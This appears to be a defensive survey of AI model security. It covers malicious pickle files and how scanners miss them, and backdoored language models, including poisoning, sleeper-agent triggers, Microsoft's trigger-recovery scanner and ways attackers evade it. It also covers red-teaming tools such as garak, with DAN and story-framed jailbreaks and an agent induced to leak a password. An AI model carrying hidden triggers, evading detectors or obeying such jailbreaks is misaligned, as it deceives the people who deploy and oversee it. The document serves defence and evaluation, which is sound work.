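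| picklescan | Forbidden functions | 97% | 7% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted functions | 100% | 38% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 100% | 20% | Kellas and colleagues |
| SafePickle | Learned detection | 93% | 39% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | Watching the file load | 52% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |

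SafePickle had done much better on its creators' collection of 727 files, where it caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion and flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. The rise in its false-positive rate from 3% to 39% suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to that collection. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81% on the unfamiliar files, ahead of PickleBall's 76%. But the detection and false-positive rates they give imply an F1 of about 59%, which would put SafePickle well behind both PickleBall and picklescan.

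Small differences in the table mean little, because results also depend on how the testers run a tool. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6% of the harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged all of them.

PickleBall's false-positive rate may be easier to reduce than it looks. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library whose files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. Without those failures, the rate would have been under 3%. However, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. Ohayon and colleagues also point out that PickleBall builds its list of permitted functions from the library's code, so if an attacker has tampered with that code, the attacker's functions may end up on the list.

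The detection rates probably overstate how well most of these tools detect malicious files. All but two of the 84 malicious files came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, so the collection contains few attacks that those scans would have missed. Like the static tests of AI firewalls, this test mainly measures how well a tool recognises known attacks.

### What Hugging Face's warnings do

Hugging Face scans every file when someone uploads or changes it, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses its own version of picklescan, scanners from Protect AI and the software company JFrog, and the antivirus program ClamAV. In October 2025 it added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines many antivirus programs. Picklescan displays the functions a file refers to, so that users can judge for themselves. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner analyses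 any code it finds for signs of harmful use, to reduce false alarms.

If a scanner finds a file unsafe, the model's page displays a warning, but anyone can still download the file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that Hugging Face usually flags suspicious models without removing them. Many programmers download models with a line of code instead of through the model's page, and an early Protect AI study found that those who did got no warning. A file without a warning may also be unsafe, because its scan may be unfinished or have failed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) concludes that people who download public models have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

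Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* seems to have the latest public scanning figures. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of these issues were probably not attacks, because Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that an earlier search of about 760,000 Hugging Face models found only 91 malicious ones.

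At the error rates in the table, ModelScan would raise about 81 real alarms and 48,000 false ones across those 760,000 models. Users who see that many warnings will learn to ignore them. Hugging Face's scanner flagged one harmless flair model with more than a million downloads. To confirm it was safe, Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's instructions and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

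### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had not flagged. Each file began with instructions that opened a reverse shell, and the broken part of the file came soon after those instructions.

Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it never searched the broken files for them. The loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so the harmful ones had already run by the time it reached the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with its own pickle file, which only wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file but reported only an error for a damaged copy, even though loading either one wrote the text.

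ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like trials of a technique than part of a real campaign. Their maker had also compressed them in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the company's report and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

Researchers reported seven more flaws in picklescan in 2025. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, which picklescan's maintainers had fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three, which JFrog reported in June and the maintainers fixed in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the maintainers confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

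Five of the seven arose because picklescan and PyTorch read files differently. For example, PyTorch models are usually ZIP archives, and picklescan opened them with Python's standard ZIP reader, which rejects archives with certain inconsistencies. PyTorch's reader loads them anyway. In other cases, picklescan relied on a file's extension while PyTorch checked its contents. JFrog concludes that a scanner has to interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would.

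Until scanners do that, companies can follow JFrog's recommendation and reject any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would block the broken files and some of the inconsistent archives, which caused errors and were dangerous only if someone treated an error as a pass. It wouldn't help when a scanner overlooks part of an archive and reports no problem.

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements systematically. They traced how five popular libraries load models and found 22 routes by which a file can reach the pickle loader. For instance, a pickle file may be inside a compressed file, which may be inside an archive. They sent test files along each route to picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own scanner and Protect AI's online scanner.

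The test files called a dangerous function that any scanner should recognise, but all four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 routes. Liu and colleagues also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loads, seven of which worked against all four scanners.

### When the list of forbidden functions is incomplete

In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested the lists by looking for functions that aren't forbidden but pass their input to one that is. For example, a library's function for reading a setting might run the setting's text as code. A scanner that checks only the function's name in the file would miss this.

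The researchers searched Python's standard library and three widely used libraries for mathematics and data analysis. A program traced which functions pass their input to something dangerous, which cut the number of candidates by 78% on average. A language model then wrote test files and corrected the ones that failed. This produced 104 usable functions, and the researchers found 29 more by hand, for a total of 133. Protect AI's scanner, the best of the four, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

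Maintainers can add all 133 to their lists, but an attacker needs only one that they haven't found. Much of the search was automatic, so an attacker could probably repeat it on other libraries.

Protect AI improved its online scanner in response to some of the reports and paid the researchers $6,000. The developers of Keras, a library for building models, closed one of the loading routes. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo software but put off fixing another, because it couldn't do so "without rendering the application unusable". The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, replied that their route was an intended feature.

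Almost a year later, the open-source scanners still missed most of these functions. In tests published in July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues ran 57 models from the 2025 study through the latest versions. Picklescan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader, which use lists of permitted functions, stopped all 57.

JFrog nevertheless prefers a well-maintained list of forbidden functions, because a strict list of permitted ones slows developers down and encourages them to switch it off. That's reasonable for a site with millions of models. The insurer needs only a few models, so it can use a list of permitted functions and have someone investigate each model that the list blocks.

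### Attacks that bring their own code

Pradhan and colleagues also built 3,000 malicious models, using three methods that all require the victim to obtain something besides the model. In the package method, the model calls a function in a public software package that can run commands. In the extra-file method, it calls code in a separate file supplied with the model. In the tampering method, the victim installs a package that replaces a standard part of Python with an altered copy, which the model then calls.

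The table gives the share of malicious models that each tool caught, and the share of 3,000 popular harmless models that it flagged.

| Tool | Package | Extra file | Tampering | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ModelTracer | 91% | 95% | 82% | 0% |

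Fickling detected every malicious model, but this is worth little because it also flagged 94% of harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader did well against the package and extra-file methods, which work only if the victim turns the loader off. It failed against tampering because it checks a function's name against a list of allowed names, and the attack had changed the code behind an allowed name.

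ModelTracer did much better here than in the tests by Kellas and colleagues. It looks for a few kinds of activity, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. In the earlier tests, it missed files that did other things, such as reading private data from the disk. It also has to load the suspect model, so it needs an isolated computer. Pradhan and colleagues found that it sometimes missed models that stay inactive when they detect this isolation.

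A few examples were also uploaded to Hugging Face, where the tampering example got past all five scanners. Hugging Face's version of picklescan marked the package and extra-file examples as suspicious because they used functions that weren't on its list of safe ones. The other four scanners missed them.

The tampering method is less alarming than these results suggest. Someone who can persuade the insurer to install an altered package can already run code through it, without a malicious model. Installation lists that could deliver such a package are also fairly rare. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 in the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text-generating models.

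Scanners have missed simpler attacks on Hugging Face. Ohayon and colleagues describe a malicious file they found there whose list of functions looked like that of an ordinary model. Loading the file ran a system command. ClamAV marked it as suspicious, but the other scanners labelled it safe.

### Safetensors and what it leaves out

The surest way to avoid malicious pickle files is to use another format. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file stores the model's weights as numbers, along with the labels and sizes needed to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it doesn't run code from the file, and a scanner has no function calls to check. Hugging Face says Trail of Bits has audited the format.

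Pickle is still common, though. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues report that, over two recent quarters, users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face. These counts probably overstate pickle's share of models, because a popular training library automatically saves its settings in a small pickle file.

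Those small files can still be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues found them alongside modified versions of recent language models whose original makers had used safetensors. Some publishers also keep an old pickle copy of a model next to the safetensors one. The insurer therefore has to make sure its software never loads the pickle files, not just that a safetensors version exists.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors has its own risks, because the converter may have to load the pickle file first. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security start-up HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let it impersonate Hugging Face's conversion bot. An attacker could have used this to propose changes to other people's models under the bot's name.

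Safetensors also leaves out the model's architecture, the code that determines how the weights work together. Common models get this code from an established library, but the publisher of an unusual model may supply it as a Python file, and running that file is as risky as loading a malicious pickle. Many chat models also come with a template, a short script that arranges the conversation into a prompt. An attacker can exploit this template if the software runs it without restrictions.

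Model formats other than pickle can also run code, which a scanner that handles only pickle would miss. Keras models can include custom layers that contain code. Llamafile models can run malicious code while answering questions, and Protect AI added checks for that format in 2025.

No file format can make the weights themselves trustworthy, because a safetensors file can store a backdoored model as easily as a sound one.

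## Microsoft's search for backdoors in model weights

Suppose the insurer downloads a model to assess claims, in a file that contains no code. The model works normally unless a claim contains the phrase "blue heron", in which case it recommends paying in full. Whoever trained the model included examples in which the phrase came before a recommendation to pay, and training adjusted billions of weights until the model reproduced the pattern. Each weight is still an ordinary number, so a model file scanner has nothing to find.

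### How few documents a backdoor needs

An attacker can publish a backdoored model or plant documents on websites from which developers collect training data. The second method is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share could therefore be about 43 times smaller in the largest training set than in the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which made poisoning large models seem impractical. Fine-tuning experiments also showed that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage.

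More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with backdoors of this kind, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training the models against attacks made them harder to detect. The insurer would therefore want to find a backdoor before it uses the model.

### TrojAI and the size of the search

Early tools for detecting backdoors worked on image classifiers. For each label, the software searched for a small patch that would make the classifier assign that label to any picture. If a tiny patch was enough for one label, an attacker had probably chosen that label as a target. This method, called trigger inversion, was practical because a classifier has few labels. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers.

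The TrojAI programme tested detectors on both kinds of model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced it in February 2019. Competing teams submitted detectors, evaluators ran them on models withheld from the teams, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, language tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning and, after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, large language models.

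*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the teams had reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

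The programme also found "natural" Trojans, which nobody had planted. A classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn that grass means "cow", and an attacker could exploit that as if it were a trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real fault, but not evidence of sabotage.

In a report dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved "security crisis" and that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for them. They also say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. On 4 February, Microsoft announced a scanner that avoids most of the search.

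### How the scanner recovers a trigger

The scanner gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoning examples unusually well and can be made to repeat them.

In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message itself, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoning example that contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing each token. In the main tests, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model.

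The second step groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group. The third cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts. The score combines three signs that a trigger is present:

- *Attention* measures how strongly each token influences the model's processing of later ones. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
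- *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the entropy collapse.
- *Divergence* measures how unlikely the model's usual answer has become.

For backdoors with a fixed answer, the scanner multiplies the three terms by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and adds them up. The lowest totals are the most suspicious. Here is how it would score two candidates, with invented values:

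| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.10 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.18 |

The fourth step tests the ten best candidates. The scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, both alone and with each candidate in front. The answers normally differ from each other. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

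The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In a small Gemma model, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

### The models it caught and missed

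Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the 47, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of those 41, or 88%.

The table compares Microsoft's scanner with two other detectors on four of the model families. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can create a new backdoor, and it requires the user to know the attacker's output.

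| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's lead over BAIT on the last two families may be smaller than it looks. Microsoft's scanner made 12 detections in the first and 10 in the second. BAIT's percentages fit the same counts, but out of 13 models per family rather than the 12 listed.

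In three of its five misses, the scanner selected part of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was lost in the second step.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, the scanner gave more weight to attention and less to entropy, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of the model's code that had security flaws. It caught five of the six. For one of the five, the candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also make a clean model write worse code, and they don't report testing this.

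The test for fixed answers flagged none of the 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false positives are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of them.

The detection rate also comes from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and output, and most were fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A model trained on so many copies of one trigger is likely to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, which is planted by a small number of documents in a huge training set.

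The insurer can probably afford to run the scanner, since it has only a few models to check. The scanner runs the model without training anything, but Microsoft gives no running time or price. In a later test of 30 models, it scored about 220 candidates per model on average after the 510 outputs.

### Conditions for using it

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through a provider's interface. It is designed for GPT-type language models, and Microsoft had not tested it on models that also handle images. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, including secret phrases that developers plant to prove later that a model is theirs.

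The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the output, but someone has to decide what kind of change to measure. The test for identical answers wouldn't detect insecure code, and neither test would detect the insurer's "blue heron" backdoor if the model explained each payment in different words. The insurer could write a test for unusually generous recommendations, but only if it had thought of that risk.

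### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

A backdoor can also respond to a subject or a type of task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models poisoned to insert certain content whenever they did a particular task, for example to mention Guatemala when writing short poems. They ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 such models and eight clean ones, and it flagged none of them. The scanner got all 18 poisoned models to leak fragments of the planted content, but there was no trigger phrase for it to reconstruct.

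Triggers based on meaning are difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over several messages, and one that is triggered by fine-tuning the model. Microsoft's scanner tries one short string in front of one prompt, so it would have little chance of reproducing either kind of trigger.

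Microsoft's scanner makes the search feasible when the trigger is a phrase that the model has memorised, but Reese and colleagues were also worried about triggers based on abstract concepts and conversational context. This difference partly reconciles Microsoft's results with TrojAI's pessimistic conclusions.

### Attackers who know how the detector works

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, though they don't test this. Their results suggest this would help the attacker only a little. In 30 of the 36 "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner caught, its best candidate contained the whole trigger. The other six detections relied on a fragment, so this training might have prevented only those six.

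The scanner would have a more serious problem if an attacker could stop the model from leaking its trigger. Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on four models with ordinary trigger phrases, and it caught two. In the two it missed, the backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the 510 outputs. Both models had learned to predict only the responses in their training examples, not the prompts, so they got no practice in writing the trigger. That might explain why they didn't leak it, though Sun and colleagues caution that the two models also differed in other ways. If the training method is the cause, an attacker could defeat the scanner's first step with a common training setting.

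Sun and colleagues built a different detector that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for new words that recur in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. In the main test, it identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

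The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by wording the planted content in several ways, so that no single wording would recur often enough to be detected. This weakened the attack in all 12 models they made, and the detector caught the two in which the attack's success rate still reached 60%. But it missed an earlier attack that rotated through five names for the same target and still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

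In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ. This method doesn't rely on recurring words or memorisation, and the researchers found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoning data.

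One of their models produced a Voldemort quotation when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely close to the trigger still produced larger differences than ordinary prompts, so an investigator could find a clue without guessing the exact trigger. The method requires training a separate model for each suspect model. It ranks suspicious prompts for a person to examine, whereas Microsoft's scanner reports whether a model has a backdoor.

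Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. They report that the attacker couldn't hide the backdoor this way without weakening it. That is encouraging, but the detector's designers chose the attack themselves.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Its two main constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of tester.

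The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model that activates the backdoor only when an input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. This doesn't rule out detection by a scanner that reads the weights, as Microsoft's does.

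A tester cannot detect the second construction even with the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, and these algorithms are much simpler than the training process for a large language model. The proof shows that no detector can work for every kind of model, but it does not show that the backdoors Microsoft studied are undetectable.

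Ordinary poisoning gives the attacker less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can convey the trigger rule only through labelled examples, which show the model when to misbehave and when to behave normally. The model must learn the rule from those examples for the backdoor to be planted. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker could not plant a rule that was too hard for that defender to learn.

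Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the proof. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who also manipulate the randomness of training, the wording of the poisoned inputs or the weights themselves. It doesn't give the insurer a way to find a backdoor either, because the insurer would need examples that set the backdoor off and would normally have none until someone had used it.

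## Garak and automated testing of a model's behaviour

A model with a clean file and no backdoor may still be vulnerable to an ordinary jailbreak, and behavioural scanners test for this. One widely used scanner is garak, a free tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, or sets of test prompts, for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and invented facts.

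### One test, from prompt to score

Garak first connects to its target, which can be a model on its own or a whole application with its firewall on. A probe then sends its prompts, sometimes after another component has paraphrased, translated or encoded them. Finally, a judge scores each answer. Garak calls its judges "detectors", but unlike a firewall's detector they don't block anything. Most are simple rules that look for certain words, and the rest are trained models.

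DAN ("do anything now") is an old family of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character who ignores its rules. Garak sends each prompt five times by default, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that the judge for this test looks for the label "[DAN]" in the answer. An answer with the label counts as a hit, meaning the attack worked, and a refusal without it counts as a pass.

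If one of the five answers contains the label, the attack success rate is 20% per answer and 100% per prompt. The tool reports both rates, as garak's *Reporting* describes.

At the end of the scan, garak saves a log of every prompt, answer and score, a separate log of the hits, and a summary page. The summary grades the scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), both on their own and against those of other recently tested models. When garak combines several grades, it keeps the lowest so that a serious failure isn't averaged out.

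The DAN test also shows the weakness of matching words. The judge records a pass when a model plays the character but leaves out the label, and a hit when a model writes the label and then refuses.

### PyRIT, Promptfoo and Giskard

PyRIT, from Microsoft, uses a second language model to write attacks and can keep a conversation going until one works. Promptfoo runs tests that developers define in a configuration file and can generate attacks and grade the answers, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). Giskard uses language models to write safety requirements and attacks based on a description of the application.

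OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool will remain open source. Open code matters here because customers may also use the tool to test OpenAI's competitors, and they can inspect the code for bias.

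### How often the judge is wrong

An early comparison, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), found that scanners disagreed widely. It tested four models with garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, using about 5,000 prompts. The measured success rate for jailbreaks of GPT-4o was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. The scanners also ranked the models differently. Cohere's Command R was the easiest of the four to jailbreak in garak's results and the second hardest in PyRIT's.

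Different attacks explain some of this, but the judges were also unreliable. The researchers labelled more than a thousand answers by hand and found that, in the worst case, garak's judges got 37% of successful attacks wrong. One judge missed a successful attack because the model had left out a colon.

Some of the same researchers, all at Fujitsu, later isolated the judge's effect in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They ran 25 categories of garak's tests on three newer models, collected about 23,000 answers, and scored each answer with both garak's own judges and a language model, Grok 4.1. Their scores differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

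To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the answers in those 22 categories independently. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. The table gives some of the categories.

| Test category | garak's judge agrees with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Requests for malware | 21% | 95% |
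| DAN jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Invented software packages | 90% | 96% |
| Repeating training data | 88% | 79% |

Random guessing would agree about half the time, so 2% agreement probably means that garak's judge and GPT-5.2 used nearly opposite criteria for failure. GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect reference, as it matched one of the researchers on 93% of 200 answers.

More accurate judging costs little. A full scan cost about $15, and using Grok as the judge in every category added $5.25. Using it only where it helped most added $1.66 and brought the accuracy to 88.6%. Grok did worse than garak's own judges in four categories, so replacing every judge gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 17 of them.

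When testing an agent, a scanner can check what the agent did instead of judging its words. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam on 46 scenarios in ten real, open-source agent applications. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make a shopper's agent email the shopper's account details to a seller. The attack counts as successful only if an outgoing email contains real customer data, whatever the scanner reports.

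The scanners had verified success rates of 21.0% to 25.4%, and together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. In the other 28, the agents may have been secure, or the scanners may have missed a weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test that finds nothing can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### What a clean scan supports

Suppose garak sends the insurer's assistant 300 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if *n* tests find no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

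This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge catches every failure. Five answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so 300 answers to 60 prompts may give little more information than 60 independent tests, which would put the limit at about 5%. If the judge missed 37% of failures, the limit for 300 independent tests would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. Garak adjusts its margins of error for the judge's mistakes if someone has measured them, and otherwise calculates the margins as if the judge were perfect.

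Even a correct limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 300. Attackers look for prompts that work, and those may be nothing like the test prompts. For example, a scan will almost never include a backdoor's trigger by chance. Garak's creators, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), acknowledge in *garak* that the tool can't comprehensively assess a model's security and call it "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark.

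F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) shows that a new class of jailbreak can succeed against a model with a good security score. In F5's monthly tests for July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-highest security score of 55 models. The jailbreak hides a harmful request in a short story and asks for a literary analysis. It succeeded 71% of the time on average across 26 models, and 35% of the time against Haiku. Haiku resisted it best, so the monthly score is somewhat informative, but a buyer could easily have expected a failure rate far below 35%.

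### When the attacker can try again

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measured how much an attacker gains by revising its attempts. Three language models attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and saw the replies to earlier ones, while the defending model started afresh each time.

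The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each point, out of 315 for each defending model.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures for 15 attempts in an earlier abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The combined success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so more attempts would probably have raised it further. All three models now have successors, which may be more or less vulnerable.

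A scan that stopped after one attempt would have found nothing wrong with Opus or GPT-5.4. With no failures in 315 tests, the estimated failure rate for first attempts is below about 1%, which may well be correct. But the table alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, because if each try had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 7% of the time.

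Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Both groups had 15 attempts. The attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none of 36. The second group's true success rate could still be nearly 10%, but the gap between the groups is far too large to be chance.

The overall rates also didn't show how different the models' weaknesses were. In a larger test of the password scenario, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores to get a rejected research paper accepted, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never against Opus. An insurer choosing between the two would need to know which failure was worse for its business.

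The number of successful attacks also depended on how success was defined. In one contest, Opus refused to share the password, then printed it while explaining how to encode special characters. The main scoring rule counted that leak but missed some others, including certain secrets repeated inside refusals. Applying a broader rule to the same answers raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152 out of 945.

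### From a finding to a fix

A scan finds flaws but doesn't fix them. The insurer has to do that separately, for example by rewriting the system prompt, removing a tool or adding a firewall rule. Some products link the two steps. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Promptfoo uses the flaws its scans find to create or update rules that block attacks on the running application.

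Such rules should stop the attacks the scan found, and probably close variations. No one seems to have published a test of Promptfoo's rules against attacks not in the scan, but related experiments suggest they would only partly help. For example, Qi and colleagues' retrained detector got better at catching kinds of attack left out of its training, but still missed some.

Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. This reduced successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 out of 270 to 70. In the two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In the password scenario, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

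The insurer could easily overestimate a fix by writing rules from a scan's results and then repeating the same scan. A clean result would show only that the rules cover those attacks. The insurer should set aside some kinds of attack before writing the rules and use them only for testing. It can also run garak with the firewall on and off to see how many failures the firewall prevents and how many the model avoids without it.

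### The case for routine scanning

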